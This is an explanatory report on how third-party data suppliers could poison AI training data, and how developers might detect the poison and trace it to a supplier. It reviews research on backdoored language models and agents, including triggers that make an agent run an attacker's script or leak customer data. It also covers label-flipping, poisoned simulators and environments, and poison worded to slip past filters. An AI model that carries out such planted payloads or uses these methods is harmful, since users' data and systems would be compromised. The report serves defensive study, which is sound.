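# Detecting and attributing training data poisoning by third-party data suppliers

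## How outside data enters a model, and what it means to poison it

Data poisoning means putting examples into a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Outsiders can do this because no developer of a large AI model writes all of its own training data. Developers scrape websites, buy datasets from sellers, pay annotation firms and individual annotators to write and judge answers, and order practice tasks from firms that make training environments. Each of these outside sources is a third-party data supplier.

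The definition of poisoning in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) requires that someone inject malicious samples deliberately. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), reports that model makers have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess, and it relays claims that experts lend their names to synthetic data. Neither is poisoning by that definition, but a developer who finds a batch of strange examples often can't tell from the examples alone whether anyone meant harm.

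### One model, stage by stage

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is a convenient example because two public documents describe its data: the summary of training content that EU law requires, and the system card, a long technical report that accompanies the release.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large corpus. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages collected by Anthropic's own crawler, datasets from the sharing platforms GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed collections, private datasets from third parties, some user chats, and text generated by other AI models. The summary does not list these sources by training stage, though the web pages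 presumably go mostly into pretraining. Those pages come from the owners of an enormous number of websites, few of whom know they are supplying training data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, points out that a large dataset may be spread across many servers or domains, and that an attacker can exploit this fragmentation to insert altered data.

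Everything after pretraining is post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate ideal answers to requests. OpenAI is clearer than Anthropic about who might write these answers. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company "and our vendors" create data, partly with experienced professionals. It also names three earlier OpenAI models as sources of synthetic data and mentions unnamed third-party models, so another company's AI can be a supplier too.

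A large contract workforce does the human part of this work. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网), follows one contractor at Mercor, a large data vendor. She joined several hundred people who wrote sample requests, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Her managers called the customer only "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training.

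Preference data consists of judgments of which of two answers is better, and preference training pushes the model toward the kind of answer the judges chose. A judge may contribute only a single click to an example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes partnerships with "data work platforms" whose workers do this preference selection, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Vendors sell environments and tasks for this training, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI. An environment is the setting in which the model acts, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is an instruction (make a pivot table of revenue by region) together with a grader that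 checks the result. Specialist startups build these, as do older annotation firms such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, and the labs' own staff. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000. The final phase of Opus 5's training used thousands of environments.

Two practices matter when tracing a bad behaviour to its source. Vendors often sell the same task to several labs, because exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. Labs also sometimes save a model's successful attempts and reuse them as examples for supervised training, so the influence of one environment can turn up in a separate dataset with a different label. Vendors don't always know how labs used their product.

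### A worked example

Suppose a developer, Alder, is training a coding assistant. It buys 50,000 pairs of requests and ideal answers from an annotation firm, Brook. In 100 of the pairs, the request mentions "the Lindqvist guideline", which doesn't exist. The ideal answer in those pairs contains code that skips the check of a website's security certificate, so an impostor site could pass for the real one. The other 49,900 pairs are sound. After training, Alder's assistant writes safe code unless a request mentions the guideline.

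The assistant now has a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. The cue, here the phrase about the guideline, is called the trigger, and the model's response, here the unsafe code, is called the payload. Zhao and colleagues also describe poisoning without a trigger, which may aim to make the model worse in general or wrong about chosen inputs. Ordinary testing tends to reveal a general decline but can miss a backdoor, because large networks can memorise a few odd examples without losing accuracy on everything else.

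The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples, 100 in this case. The poison share is the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, so it depends on which data is included. The share is 0.2% of Brook's delivery, and it falls to 0.02% if Alder mixes in 450,000 pairs from other sources. If each poisoned pair is 500 tokens long, the share of a 10-trillion-token pretraining corpus is about five parts in a billion. The count is 100 in every case. Whether an attack's success depends on the count or the share matters a great deal to a developer with a huge corpus, because experimenters have planted backdoors with as few as 250 documents, which would be a tiny share of such a corpus.

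Alder would measure how well the backdoor works by sending many requests containing the trigger and recording the attack success rate, the share of tests in which the payload appears. That rate means little without the number of tries allowed per test. If the payload appears on 5% of single tries, it will appear at least once in ten independent tries about 40% of the time. Anthropic's system card gives a real example from a different kind of attack, in which attackers place text on a web page to hijack the model. Against one configuration of Opus 5, 3.7% of single attempts succeeded, but with ten attempts per scenario, the attackers succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios (8.5%).

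Brook could have planted the same backdoor at any stage, and the poisoned example would have looked different each time.

| Stage | One training example | A poisoned version |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A document | A tutorial that cites the Lindqvist guideline beside code with no certificate check |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A request and an ideal answer | The request cites the guideline; the ideal answer skips the check |
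| Preference training | A request, two answers and a choice | The request cites the guideline; the annotator picks the unsafe answer |
| Reinforcement learning | A task and its grader | The task cites the guideline; the grader gives full marks only to code that skips the check |

The reinforcement learning case differs from the others because Brook's files need not contain any unsafe code. The model writes the code itself during training, and the grader rewards it. However, a model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score, and Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. So the poisoned grader probably works only if the model already produces the unsafe code occasionally.

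### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Poisoning raises three separate questions: whether the model is compromised, which examples compromised it, and which supplier delivered those examples. Discussions of poisoning often conflate them, but answering one may leave the others open.

Suppose a customer complains, and Alder's engineers type in the phrase and see the unsafe code appear. They now know that the model is compromised, but they still have to search half a million pairs to find the poisoned ones. If a reviewer instead comes across the 100 strange pairs in the files, Alder still doesn't know whether the model learned anything from them. There may have been too few, or later training may have overwritten their effect. Alder could even identify the supplier without finding any poisoned pairs, by retraining without Brook's data and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

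Tracing poisoned examples to their supplier is easy if Alder kept each delivery separate. If Alder pooled the deliveries and discarded the source labels, or if two suppliers delivered the same text, it can find the poisoned examples and still be unable to tell which supplier was responsible.

### Supplier, author and attacker

Even identifying the supplier may not identify the culprit. The supplier delivered the data to the developer, the author wrote the poisoned examples, and the attacker is whoever wanted the behaviour in the model. These may be one party or several. For example, a criminal group might have paid Cole, one of Brook's several hundred contractors, to write the 100 pairs because it plans to impersonate websites that Alder's customers' software connects to. Brook's only fault would be that it failed to notice.

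A supplier can become a victim in other ways. Intruders might get into Brook's systems and add examples under its name. This is a realistic worry, since Mercor, a vendor to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a security breach in 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Brook might also have bought the bad data from another supplier. The startup Deeptune, for example, sold training environments to leading labs and to Mercor before Mercor acquired it, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. Or a contractor in a hurry might paste in a chatbot's output. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked how a manager can make sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs". If a chatbot wrote the bad examples, the fault may lie in its own training data.

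On the open web, data passes through more parties, and they know less about each other. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) divides the parties that control data into creators, who make it; hosts, who store it and may not know that it belongs to any dataset; aggregators, who define the collection; and users, who train on it. For a poisoned forum comment, these would be the commenter, the forum, an archive such as Common Crawl, and Alder. Alder can easily name the archive and the forum, but neither did anything wrong, and the commenter may have used a throwaway account.

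All this limits how useful it is to identify the supplier. If Alder drops Brook, Cole can sign up with another firm next week. Identifying Brook still helps, because Alder then knows which other deliveries to pull, and because Brook is probably the only party whose payroll and task logs could lead to Cole. Brook's other customers would also want to know. Mercor already works for competing American labs and is now looking for clients among Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, so one dishonest contractor at such a vendor could reach several rival models.

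### Who can see what

The developer is in the best position to look for poisoning. It holds the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the logs of the training runs, and it can retrain the model if it is willing to pay. But a developer that has this access may not have used it to look for poisoning. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran automated tools over summaries of about 1.5 million practice episodes from the final phase of training. Claude models then read roughly 400 transcripts in full, and a human checked the noteworthy claims. This review is thorough by the standards of public disclosure, but Anthropic was looking for cheating and unexpected actions by the model, not sabotage by a supplier. A developer also can't see who at a supplier wrote each example, what help they had, or on whose behalf they wrote it.

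An outside buyer of the model can send it requests and read the replies, and can study the weights if the developer has published them. The buyer cannot see the training data or the logs, and the public summaries reveal little of what is missing. In the summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI entered "N/A" in the field for listing private datasets from third parties and added that the data spans "a diverse set of domains and contexts". The rules allow this. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to list such datasets only if they are already publicly known, and it does not require them to disclose the exact mix of sources.

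The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. It has found 80 of them and lists 46 models that it believes should have one and don't. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Opus 5 a C and a D+. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL complained that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled and that most had left out which version of Common Crawl they used. A company that buys Alder's assistant could not learn from such a summary that Brook exists.

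### Four answers

Developers can respond to the threat in four main ways. They can screen the data for poison before training on it. They can run a model audit, a search for hidden behaviours in the trained system, with or without access to its internals. They can attempt a traceback, which starts from an observed bad output and works back to the examples or the supplier responsible. Traceback often relies on training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Adding up those estimates for one supplier is one way to get a responsibility score, a number for how strongly that supplier's data is tied to the output. A removal test can then check the suspicion by retraining without the suspect data, or approximating that, to see whether the behaviour goes away. Finally, developers can keep provenance records, which state where each piece of data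 came from, who handled it and how it changed. Screening can begin before any model exists, but the screener doesn't know what the trigger looks like. An audit has to find the trigger or some internal sign of it, and a traceback can't begin until somebody has seen a bad output. Provenance records don't detect poison, but without them Alder could find all 100 pairs and still not know that they came from Brook.

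## The evidence that a data supplier can plant a hidden behaviour

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must get poisoned examples into the training data, and the model must then learn the behaviour and keep it through later training. A vendor already has the access that a stranger on the web would have to gain, because the developer pays the vendor to supply data. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the data.

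### Getting into scraped data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on ten image datasets. The publishers distribute each dataset as a list of web addresses, most with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and then anyone can buy them. Whoever buys a listed domain controls the images that later developers download from it, but not the captions.

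In 2022 the team checked every domain on the lists to see which had lapsed and were for sale. A buyer with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in any of the ten datasets, and 0.79% in the most exposed one. Controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the large datasets, would have cost $60. Some earlier attacks on image models had needed only about that share, although those attackers could also change the captions.

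The other attack targets text from Wikipedia. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the site, which a program makes by copying articles in a documented order. An attacker can therefore predict, to the minute, when the program will copy a given article, and edit the article just before then. The edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverts it on the live site. The timing matters because volunteers revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, so a malicious edit made at a random time would seldom reach a training set.

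Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted checks that detect a swapped image, so the prices apply to 2022 and 2023. The study examined access to the training data and did not establish what a language model would learn from such pages.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, and supported this with a conservative estimate from Carlini's work that well-timed edits could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, with the poisoned documents at random positions. They then post-trained each model on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on judgments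 of which answer is better.

The results depended heavily on the payload. One trigger made the model reply in gibberish, and after post-training it still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. This attack had a measurable effect even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. Another trigger made the model repeat confidential text from its context. Counting the best of ten attempts, this attack leaked more than a handcrafted attack on clean models did. Poisoning also changed which of two products or factual claims a model favoured, without any trigger.

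But a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not survive post-training intact. It made the replies incoherent instead. A plausible reason is that safety training works directly against complying with such requests, while ordinary post-training does not teach a model how to respond to a meaningless string.

### An agent that runs the attacker's code

A backdoored agent that acts on a computer can do much more damage than a model that outputs gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, trained agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so they can change what runs on the user's machine without changing the command planted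 in the model.

The team trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of this data, or about half a million short documents. The post-training data was all clean. It consisted of roughly 144,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, about 9,400 safety comparisons for DPO, and 200 terminal tasks for reinforcement learning. The team trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds.

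They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Paths like that could occur naturally on the target company's machines, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the model was deployed.

For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 test requests that reused no file paths from the poison, and sampled 32 replies to each. Their main measure counts a request as a success for the attacker if any of the 32 replies contains the payload. The appendix also gives the single-try rate. The table shows both measures at the end of post-training, averaged over the three seeds.

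| Model | Trigger | Payload in any of 32 tries | Payload in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7B | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4B | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6B | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue that the 32-try measure is appropriate because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is fair, but a user's risk in any one exchange is the single-try figure, which is still about one in two for the 4B model and the file path.

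Comparing the two columns also shows that the rare string triggers the payload fairly often on a minority of requests and hardly ever on the rest. If every triggered request had the same 1.8% chance of producing the payload, 32 tries would have produced it at least once for about 44% of requests, but the actual figure was 10.5%. An engineer who guessed the right trigger could therefore try it on a handful of requests and see nothing.

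The backdoor survived clean post-training. For the 4B model and the file path, the 32-try rate rose from an average of 30.2% just after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was probably low at first because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, so teaching it to act as an agent also made the backdoor usable.

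Ordinary testing would not have revealed the hidden behaviour either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. They also did about as well as the clean model on terminal tasks. After post-training, the poisoned models produced the payload in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, and models trained without poison never produced it.

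The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant met the trigger and responded with the payload. Others were ordinary technical prose that mentioned the connection as a fact. The table above shows results for the prose. With sample conversations, the 4B model's 32-try rate for the file path was only 3.2%. Prose is also harder to distinguish from other web text, which makes the more effective documents harder to screen out.

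There is reason for some caution about the 92.7%. The file-path requests were for setup tasks, for which an engineer might well download and run a script. The team deliberately excluded download and installation requests from the rare-string tests, so the difference in requests may explain part of the gap between the two triggers. The trigger-free checks used plain terminal tasks rather than setup requests containing another company's path, which leaves some doubt about how much the word "anthropic" itself contributed. Results also varied a lot between seeds. For the 1.7B model and the file path, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

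Smaller doses were much less effective. In single runs of the 4B model with the rare string, the 32-try rate fell from 20.0% at a 0.1% share to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% (0.07% per try) with only 2,500 documents. The payload never appeared in five runs with 250 documents across all three model sizes, although other researchers have planted a simpler behaviour with that number. An attacker who needed 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would have to place 10 billion tokens in it, which would take much more work than buying a few expired domains.

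The attack was more successful on larger models in every configuration where it worked at all. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. This is an extrapolation, since their largest model is tiny by current standards, but the trend gives no reason to expect that scale will solve the problem.

### Annotators who can only choose

An annotator who picks the better of two answers has much less room for sabotage than someone who writes documents. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr used poisoned human feedback to plant a jailbreak backdoor, a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests in general. But in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) class Rando and Tramèr's attacker as a strong one, who can insert or replace whole examples. They consider it more realistic that an annotator can't change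 the text and can only choose the wrong answer.

A wrong verdict does harm through the reward model, a separate model that learns to score answers as the annotators would. Let r(x, y) be the score it gives to answer y to request x. Training models the probability that a person prefers y to another answer z as σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where the function σ turns any number into a probability, giving one half for zero and close to one for large positive numbers. It then adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Suppose a dishonest annotator picks the longer answer whenever two are about equally good. The reward model will learn to score longer answers higher, and the assistant trained to maximise that score will become long-winded.

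Kusaka and colleagues used an existing attack that has this aim to flip 5% of the labels in two public preference datasets, then trained three language models on the altered data using DPO. Average reply length rose by between 25% and 163%, depending on the model and dataset.

They then looked for ways to do this with fewer label flips. Each comparison has a vector, which is the difference between the reward model's internal features for the two answers. These vectors form the columns of a matrix Φ, and ζ is the list of the attacker's label changes. If the features stay fixed during training and some idealised assumptions hold, the attack affects the final reward model only through the product Φζ. The larger dataset had 160,800 comparisons, while the models had between 3,072 and 5,120 features. Many different sets of label changes therefore give the same product, and the attacker can search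 for the one with the fewest flips.

On that dataset, the search cut the number of flips by 20% to 30%. It cut them by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, but not at all on a small dataset of 3,820, because the models had more features than training comparisons. The attack with fewer flips was sometimes less effective in practice. On the largest dataset, it lengthened one model's replies by 27% on average instead of 55%.

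Even with these reductions, the attack is a lot of work for one person. Flipping 5% of 160,800 labels means flipping 8,040, and a 30% reduction still leaves about 5,600. The method also assumes that the attacker can see the entire labelled dataset, which fits a dishonest annotation firm, or an intruder in its systems, much better than one contractor among several hundred. A general preference for long answers is not a backdoor, since it needs no trigger and anyone can notice it.

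In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) worked out how many preference labels an attacker must flip to reach a given target in a simplified version of DPO. Training adjusts a model's parameters according to a gradient, a vector that gives the direction and strength of the correction. They proved that flipping the label on comparison i changes the total gradient by the same vector, vᵢ = oᵢβΔψᵢ, whatever the current parameters are. Here oᵢ is the honest label (+1 or −1), β is a constant the developer sets, and Δψᵢ is the difference between the features of the two answers.

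Let g† be the gradient that the honest data would produce at the parameters the attacker wants. Training will settle at those parameters if the flips cancel g† exactly, so the attacker needs a set of comparisons whose vectors add up to −g†. The theory limits each feature vector to a length of at most 1, so one flip contributes at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. If β is 0.1 and g† has length 10, the attacker needs at least 50 flips.

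Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which no attack with K or fewer flips can succeed. These conditions are easier to meet when the individual comparisons are weak and their vectors point in different directions. A developer could in principle use such a condition as a guarantee, but only for a model as simple as the one in the theory.

They also tested two search methods on real preference data. In a set of 50 comparisons, both methods found all seven label flips that led to the target, and one method took well under a millisecond. But the researchers had created the target by flipping those seven labels, so they knew that a small solution existed. The test shows that an attacker who holds the data can find the right labels quickly, but not whether a behaviour worth planting would need so few flips.

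### Purchased demonstrations

A vendor that sells worked examples can plant a hidden behaviour much more easily. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from the software company ServiceNow, studied traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Developers use them as demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning. The hidden behaviour was to send a user's private information to an outside server.

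In a simulated retail service with about 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 80, the agent leaked data in 1% of triggered tasks, and with 100 it leaked data in 97%. The jump is so steep that the exact threshold is probably specific to this set-up and would change with a different model or a longer training run. In a web-browsing test with about 45,000 examples, 225 poisoned ones were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 raised the rate to 99%. The agent had one attempt at each task, and all rates are averages over two or three runs.

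A hundred examples is a tiny order for an annotation firm, and thousands of times fewer than the half million documents in the main pretraining experiments. The comparison is loose because the models and payloads differ, but it is consistent with the intuition that poison added near the end of training competes with less clean data.

A buyer who judged the data by task performance would have been satisfied with it. The poisoned models completed as many ordinary tasks as models trained on clean traces, and more than models with no such training. Boisvert and colleagues then trained one of the poisoned models further with reinforcement learning on 200 clean retail tasks. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, which it could do while also leaking the customer's address.

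Larger models were no safer. When poisoned examples made up 5% of the data, the attack succeeded in 47% of tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model and in 99.7% with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A different payload, which sent the agent to the attacker's website, had a lower success rate, 69%, and severely disrupted the agent's ordinary work during triggered tasks. Hidden behaviour seems easiest to plant when it doesn't interfere with that work.

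The wording of the trigger also affected how often it worked. In the web test, a trigger made of natural-sounding text worked 98% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8% of the time. Hu and colleagues also found that their file paths worked better than their rare string. This makes detection harder, because the random strings that work less well are the ones that stand out when someone looks through the data.

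Boisvert and colleagues also tested four off-the-shelf safety filters, models that flag harmful content, on the poisoned datasets. On the retail data, the filter that caught the most poison flagged 7.8% of the poisoned examples and 51.8% of the clean ones, because real retail tasks are full of addresses and card numbers. On the web data, no filter caught more than 7.5% of the poison. Nobody had tuned these filters to detect sabotaged traces, so the result is little evidence of how well a purpose-built filter could work, but it does show that developers can't rely on a general safety filter to solve the problem.

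*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft's security research group and its AI red team, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can hijack coding agents after pretraining and lead to remote code execution. Hu and colleagues produced the same kind of outcome through scraped text, but a vendor controls this route directly.

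### Poisoned environments

Some suppliers provide environments and never handle the training examples. Developers often run a strong "teacher" model in an environment, record what it does, and train a cheaper "student" model on the records. If the environment contains a hidden instruction and the teacher follows it, the developer's own pipeline will produce the poisoned examples.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this by placing an instruction to leak data in a tool's reply or in the code of a web page, where a human visitor would not see it. In the retail test, 200 of 4,000 training examples were poisoned, and the student model leaked data in every task where it met the same instruction. In the web test, 1,242 of roughly 54,000 examples were poisoned, and the student model leaked data in 92% of such tasks. The web examples had already passed two rounds of checks in which other AI models judged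 whether each record made sense as a demonstration.

Prompt injection, which hides commands in text that an agent reads, explains only part of this result. Students without the poisoned training obeyed the same instruction in 17% of retail tasks and 41% of web tasks, and the poisoned training made obedience nearly certain. However, the attacker has to put the full instruction in front of the agent again after deployment, and a suspicious command is easier to spot than an innocent phrase or file path.

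One of the safety filters did much better here on the web data, flagging 69% of the poisoned examples and none of the clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the roughly 370 poisoned examples it missed would still be enough, because 225 had some effect when they poisoned the data directly. This is a reasonable guess rather than a result, since the 225 figure comes from a different attack. On the retail data, the best filter caught only 21% of the poisoned examples and flagged half of the clean ones.

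In the Lindqvist example, Brook's poisoned task needed a grader that rewarded unsafe code. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can sometimes plant a hidden behaviour without changing the grader. The setting is reinforcement learning for robots and video games, where a developer may download someone else's simulator and calculate the rewards privately. The attacker builds the simulator but can neither see nor change the rewards.

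The attack relies on random actions being a bad strategy in almost any task. The simulator occasionally shows the agent the trigger. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulation continues as normal. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a while, which usually earns a poor reward. The agent gradually learns to avoid this by obeying the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, as long as random behaviour is never optimal, any agent that is optimal in the tampered simulator always obeys the trigger and is also optimal in the original simulator.

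In three simulated movement tasks, with the trigger in 1% of time steps, agents took the attacker's action in 92% to 99% of triggered states. In four Atari games, agents did so in at least 98% of triggered states with the trigger in only 0.3% of time steps. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones, and sometimes better. Two poisoned agents were then moved from simulation onto real robots. When the trigger appeared, one that was meant to cross an intersection safely accelerated into another robot, and one that was carrying a ball to a table turned sharply and dropped it.

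All of these agents were small control programs, and in the movement tasks the trigger was an artificial flag that the researchers added to the agent's input. It is unclear whether the method would work on a language model. An environment that sometimes ignored a coding agent's commands and ran random ones instead would probably produce odd transcripts, but a developer would have to read them to notice.

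*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports mixed results from a related experiment on coding agents that rewrite their own tools and keep the changes that do well on a benchmark. A poisoned benchmark can therefore corrupt the tools even though the model's weights stay the same. One poisoned benchmark did lead the agents to load data files with permissive functions that can be dangerous, on new tasks where the safe function would have been enough.

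Planting a specific backdoor was harder. When the benchmark only allowed the backdoor, neither of the two models tested built tools that inserted it by default. One model twice built a tool that copied the backdoor, but only into projects that already contained it. In two other cases, the agents correctly worked out that they were failing tasks because the backdoored feature was missing, but did not make adding it a general rule within the four rounds of self-modification the researchers ran.

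## Does an attack need a fixed number of examples or a fixed share?

Experiments so far have used from a hundred poisoned examples to half a million poisoned documents. Most of them can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number or the share of poisoned examples, because both rise together when researchers add poison to a dataset of fixed size. To separate the two, researchers also have to vary the amount of clean data.

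Whether an attack needs a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the data affects which suppliers a developer has to worry about. If a backdoor needs 0.1% of the training data, a hobbyist's blog is too small to be a threat, and each small source becomes less dangerous as corpora grow. If it needs 250 documents regardless of corpus size, the blog may be big enough, and so may the work of a single contractor like Cole, who wrote 100 pairs for Brook. Alder could then no longer rely on checking only its biggest suppliers.

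### The case for a fixed number

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

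A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred randomly chosen tokens, so the payload was gibberish. Anthropic says it chose gibberish because it is easy to measure and shows up in a model that has only been through pretraining. Researchers can reliably test for a payload such as vulnerable code only after fine-tuning.

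To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how improbable the tokens are and is very high for random text. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. This figure is an average over outputs, so it doesn't measure how often a triggered prompt produced gibberish (the attack success rate).

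The attack failed at all four model sizes with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four with 250, where perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 600-million-parameter model, which had the highest share of poisoned data, was affected latest and least. With 500 poisoned documents, the perplexity curves for the four sizes largely overlapped.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the smallest model's standard run and 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the largest model's. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, although the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller.

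But model size and clean data grew together in that comparison. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset some of the dilution from the extra clean data. The runs that changed only the amount of data covered just a fourfold range, at the two smaller model sizes. This uncertainty hardly matters for a developer who scales model size and data together, but it would matter for a small model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, where the poisoned share could fall much further without any increase in model size.

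Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different payload, which made the model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, with one try per prompt, depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But when they put many poisoned examples in the same batch (the group of examples used for one update of the weights), the attack required more of them. They guess that an attack requires a certain number of successive updates that include poison, so the number of examples would be a proxy for the number of those updates.

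### The same test in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to a paid vendor's situation. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger of three Latin-sounding words was present. They varied the dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and attack success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. In a similar experiment, which trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

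They also searched for a formula that fits the Llama results. With n examples in total and β of them poisoned, it is

ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where ASR is the attack success rate. For a 50% rate, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. A fixed share would have required a hundred times as many. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so it is a summary of their range and a poor guide beyond it.

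In the Llama experiment, the team added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, for every poisoned example. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, from which the model learns little about when to refuse. The experiment therefore shows that adding *unrelated* clean data hardly weakens a backdoor, but not what a large amount of directly relevant clean data would do.

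Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors. Once the German payload was working nearly every time in Pythia, at least 1,700 further clean steps slowly reduced the rate, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been distributed. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 later clean examples brought the rate close to zero. Training directly against the payload was much faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 German questions with English answers, none containing the trigger, cut the rate to below 30%. A defender would have to guess the payload to do this deliberately, although ordinary safety training does it for some payloads. The team did not post-train the 72 main models, so although 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish payload, more may be needed for it to survive post-training.

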